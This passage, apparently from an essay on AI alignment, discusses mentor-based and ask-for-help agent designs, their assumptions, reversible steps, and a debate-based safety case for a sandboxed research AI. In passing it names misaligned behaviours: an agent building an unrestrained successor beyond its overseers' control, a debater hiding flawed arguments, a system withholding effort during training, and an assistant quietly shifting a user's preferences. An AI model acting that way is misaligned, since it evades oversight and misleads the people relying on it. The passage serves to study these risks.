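Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will never be the first to cause an unprecedented event that has a short enough description. Each additional bit of description doubles the L required, so an event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L of at least about 10³⁰. They also note that the ideal agent is not computable, that it avoids good new events as well as bad ones, and that it might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

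### The assumptions in advanced systems

These guarantees are only as good as the mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster at each decision has a 37% chance of avoiding disaster over a million decisions, and an agent that matches the mentor is no safer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to build an application that has no mentor who is almost always safe. A mentor does have an easier task than a reviewer, because a mentor only needs to know one safe action, while a reviewer has to recognise every dangerous one. This helps when doing nothing is safe, but it helps less when a system proposes work beyond the mentor's understanding and doing nothing is also harmful.

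The similarity assumption is even weaker. The CoinRun agents mostly asked for help only after they had run past the coin, and changes in what people want are harder to detect than a moved coin. When the sales team decides to write its own letters, the next client letter looks just like hundreds the assistant has already handled, so an assistant that asks only in unfamiliar situations will send it. Including the date as a feature would eventually make every situation unfamiliar, and the assistant would have to keep asking for as long as it ran. That may be the right outcome for online value learning, but it gives up the promise that questions will become rare.

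Asking also takes people's time, which the theory does not account for. If a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 200 actions an hour and ask about 1% of them, its staff receive 2,000 questions an hour. At two minutes per answer, the company would need 67 people to answer them. People who answer questions at that pace all day will start to approve requests without reading them.

The agent must also be willing to ask. In the theoretical designs, it follows a fixed rule for when to ask, but a trained language model has to learn this. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that current coding agents often act on incomplete instructions without asking. A more capable system might also stop asking once it is certain of what people want, as agents do in assistance games.

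### Slower action, reversible steps and help for the mentor

Developers can make the assumptions easier to meet by changing what an agent can do. The office assistant could hold every outgoing email for ten minutes and keep deleted files for a month. A mistake that someone notices in time would then do little harm, which lowers ρ. If the assistant also made fewer decisions between updates, k would fall too. These changes slow the agent down, and some tasks don't allow delay. A self-driving car can't wait ten minutes before braking, and missing a deadline can be as irreversible as sending the wrong reply.

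*Coding Agents Are Guessing* recommends three changes: training that rewards agents for asking when an instruction is unclear, software that makes asking easy and requires confirmation for irreversible or very broad actions, and hard limits outside the model that still hold when both the model and the software around it are wrong. The hard limits matter most for deliberate misbehaviour, because they don't depend on the agent's cooperation. But someone has to identify the dangerous actions beforehand, which Cohen and Hutter's agent was meant to make unnecessary.

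*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible low-stakes setting for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. For a fixed period, such as 12 hours, the system works in a data centre with no outside connection, and it sends back a report. The company then resets the data centre, which limits how far the system can build on earlier misbehaviour. Training continues throughout. A separate copy of the system answers questions but can't run code. This prevents many irreversible actions, but people will still act on the reports, and a false result could mislead them long after the reset.

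To help people judge such work, Buhl and colleagues propose debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge decides who is right, and training rewards them accordingly. They hope this makes honesty the winning strategy. In earlier experiments, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but so far it has not done so when the information gap was small or absent. A dishonest debater may also present an argument whose flaw neither side can find. And a system could avoid trying its best arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong safety argument this way yet. Another reason for caution is that raters in a study by Shi and colleagues did worse with AI assistance on the questions the AI got wrong.

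The proposal also leaves out questions that involve value judgements, partly because human judges are more likely to be systematically biased about them. Online value learning can't leave them out, and resetting the system can't reverse its influence on people. If an assistant has spent a year shifting Maya's taste in news, restoring last year's version will not undo the shift. Safeguards against this kind of influence, such as Maya's trial week, have to come before the change.
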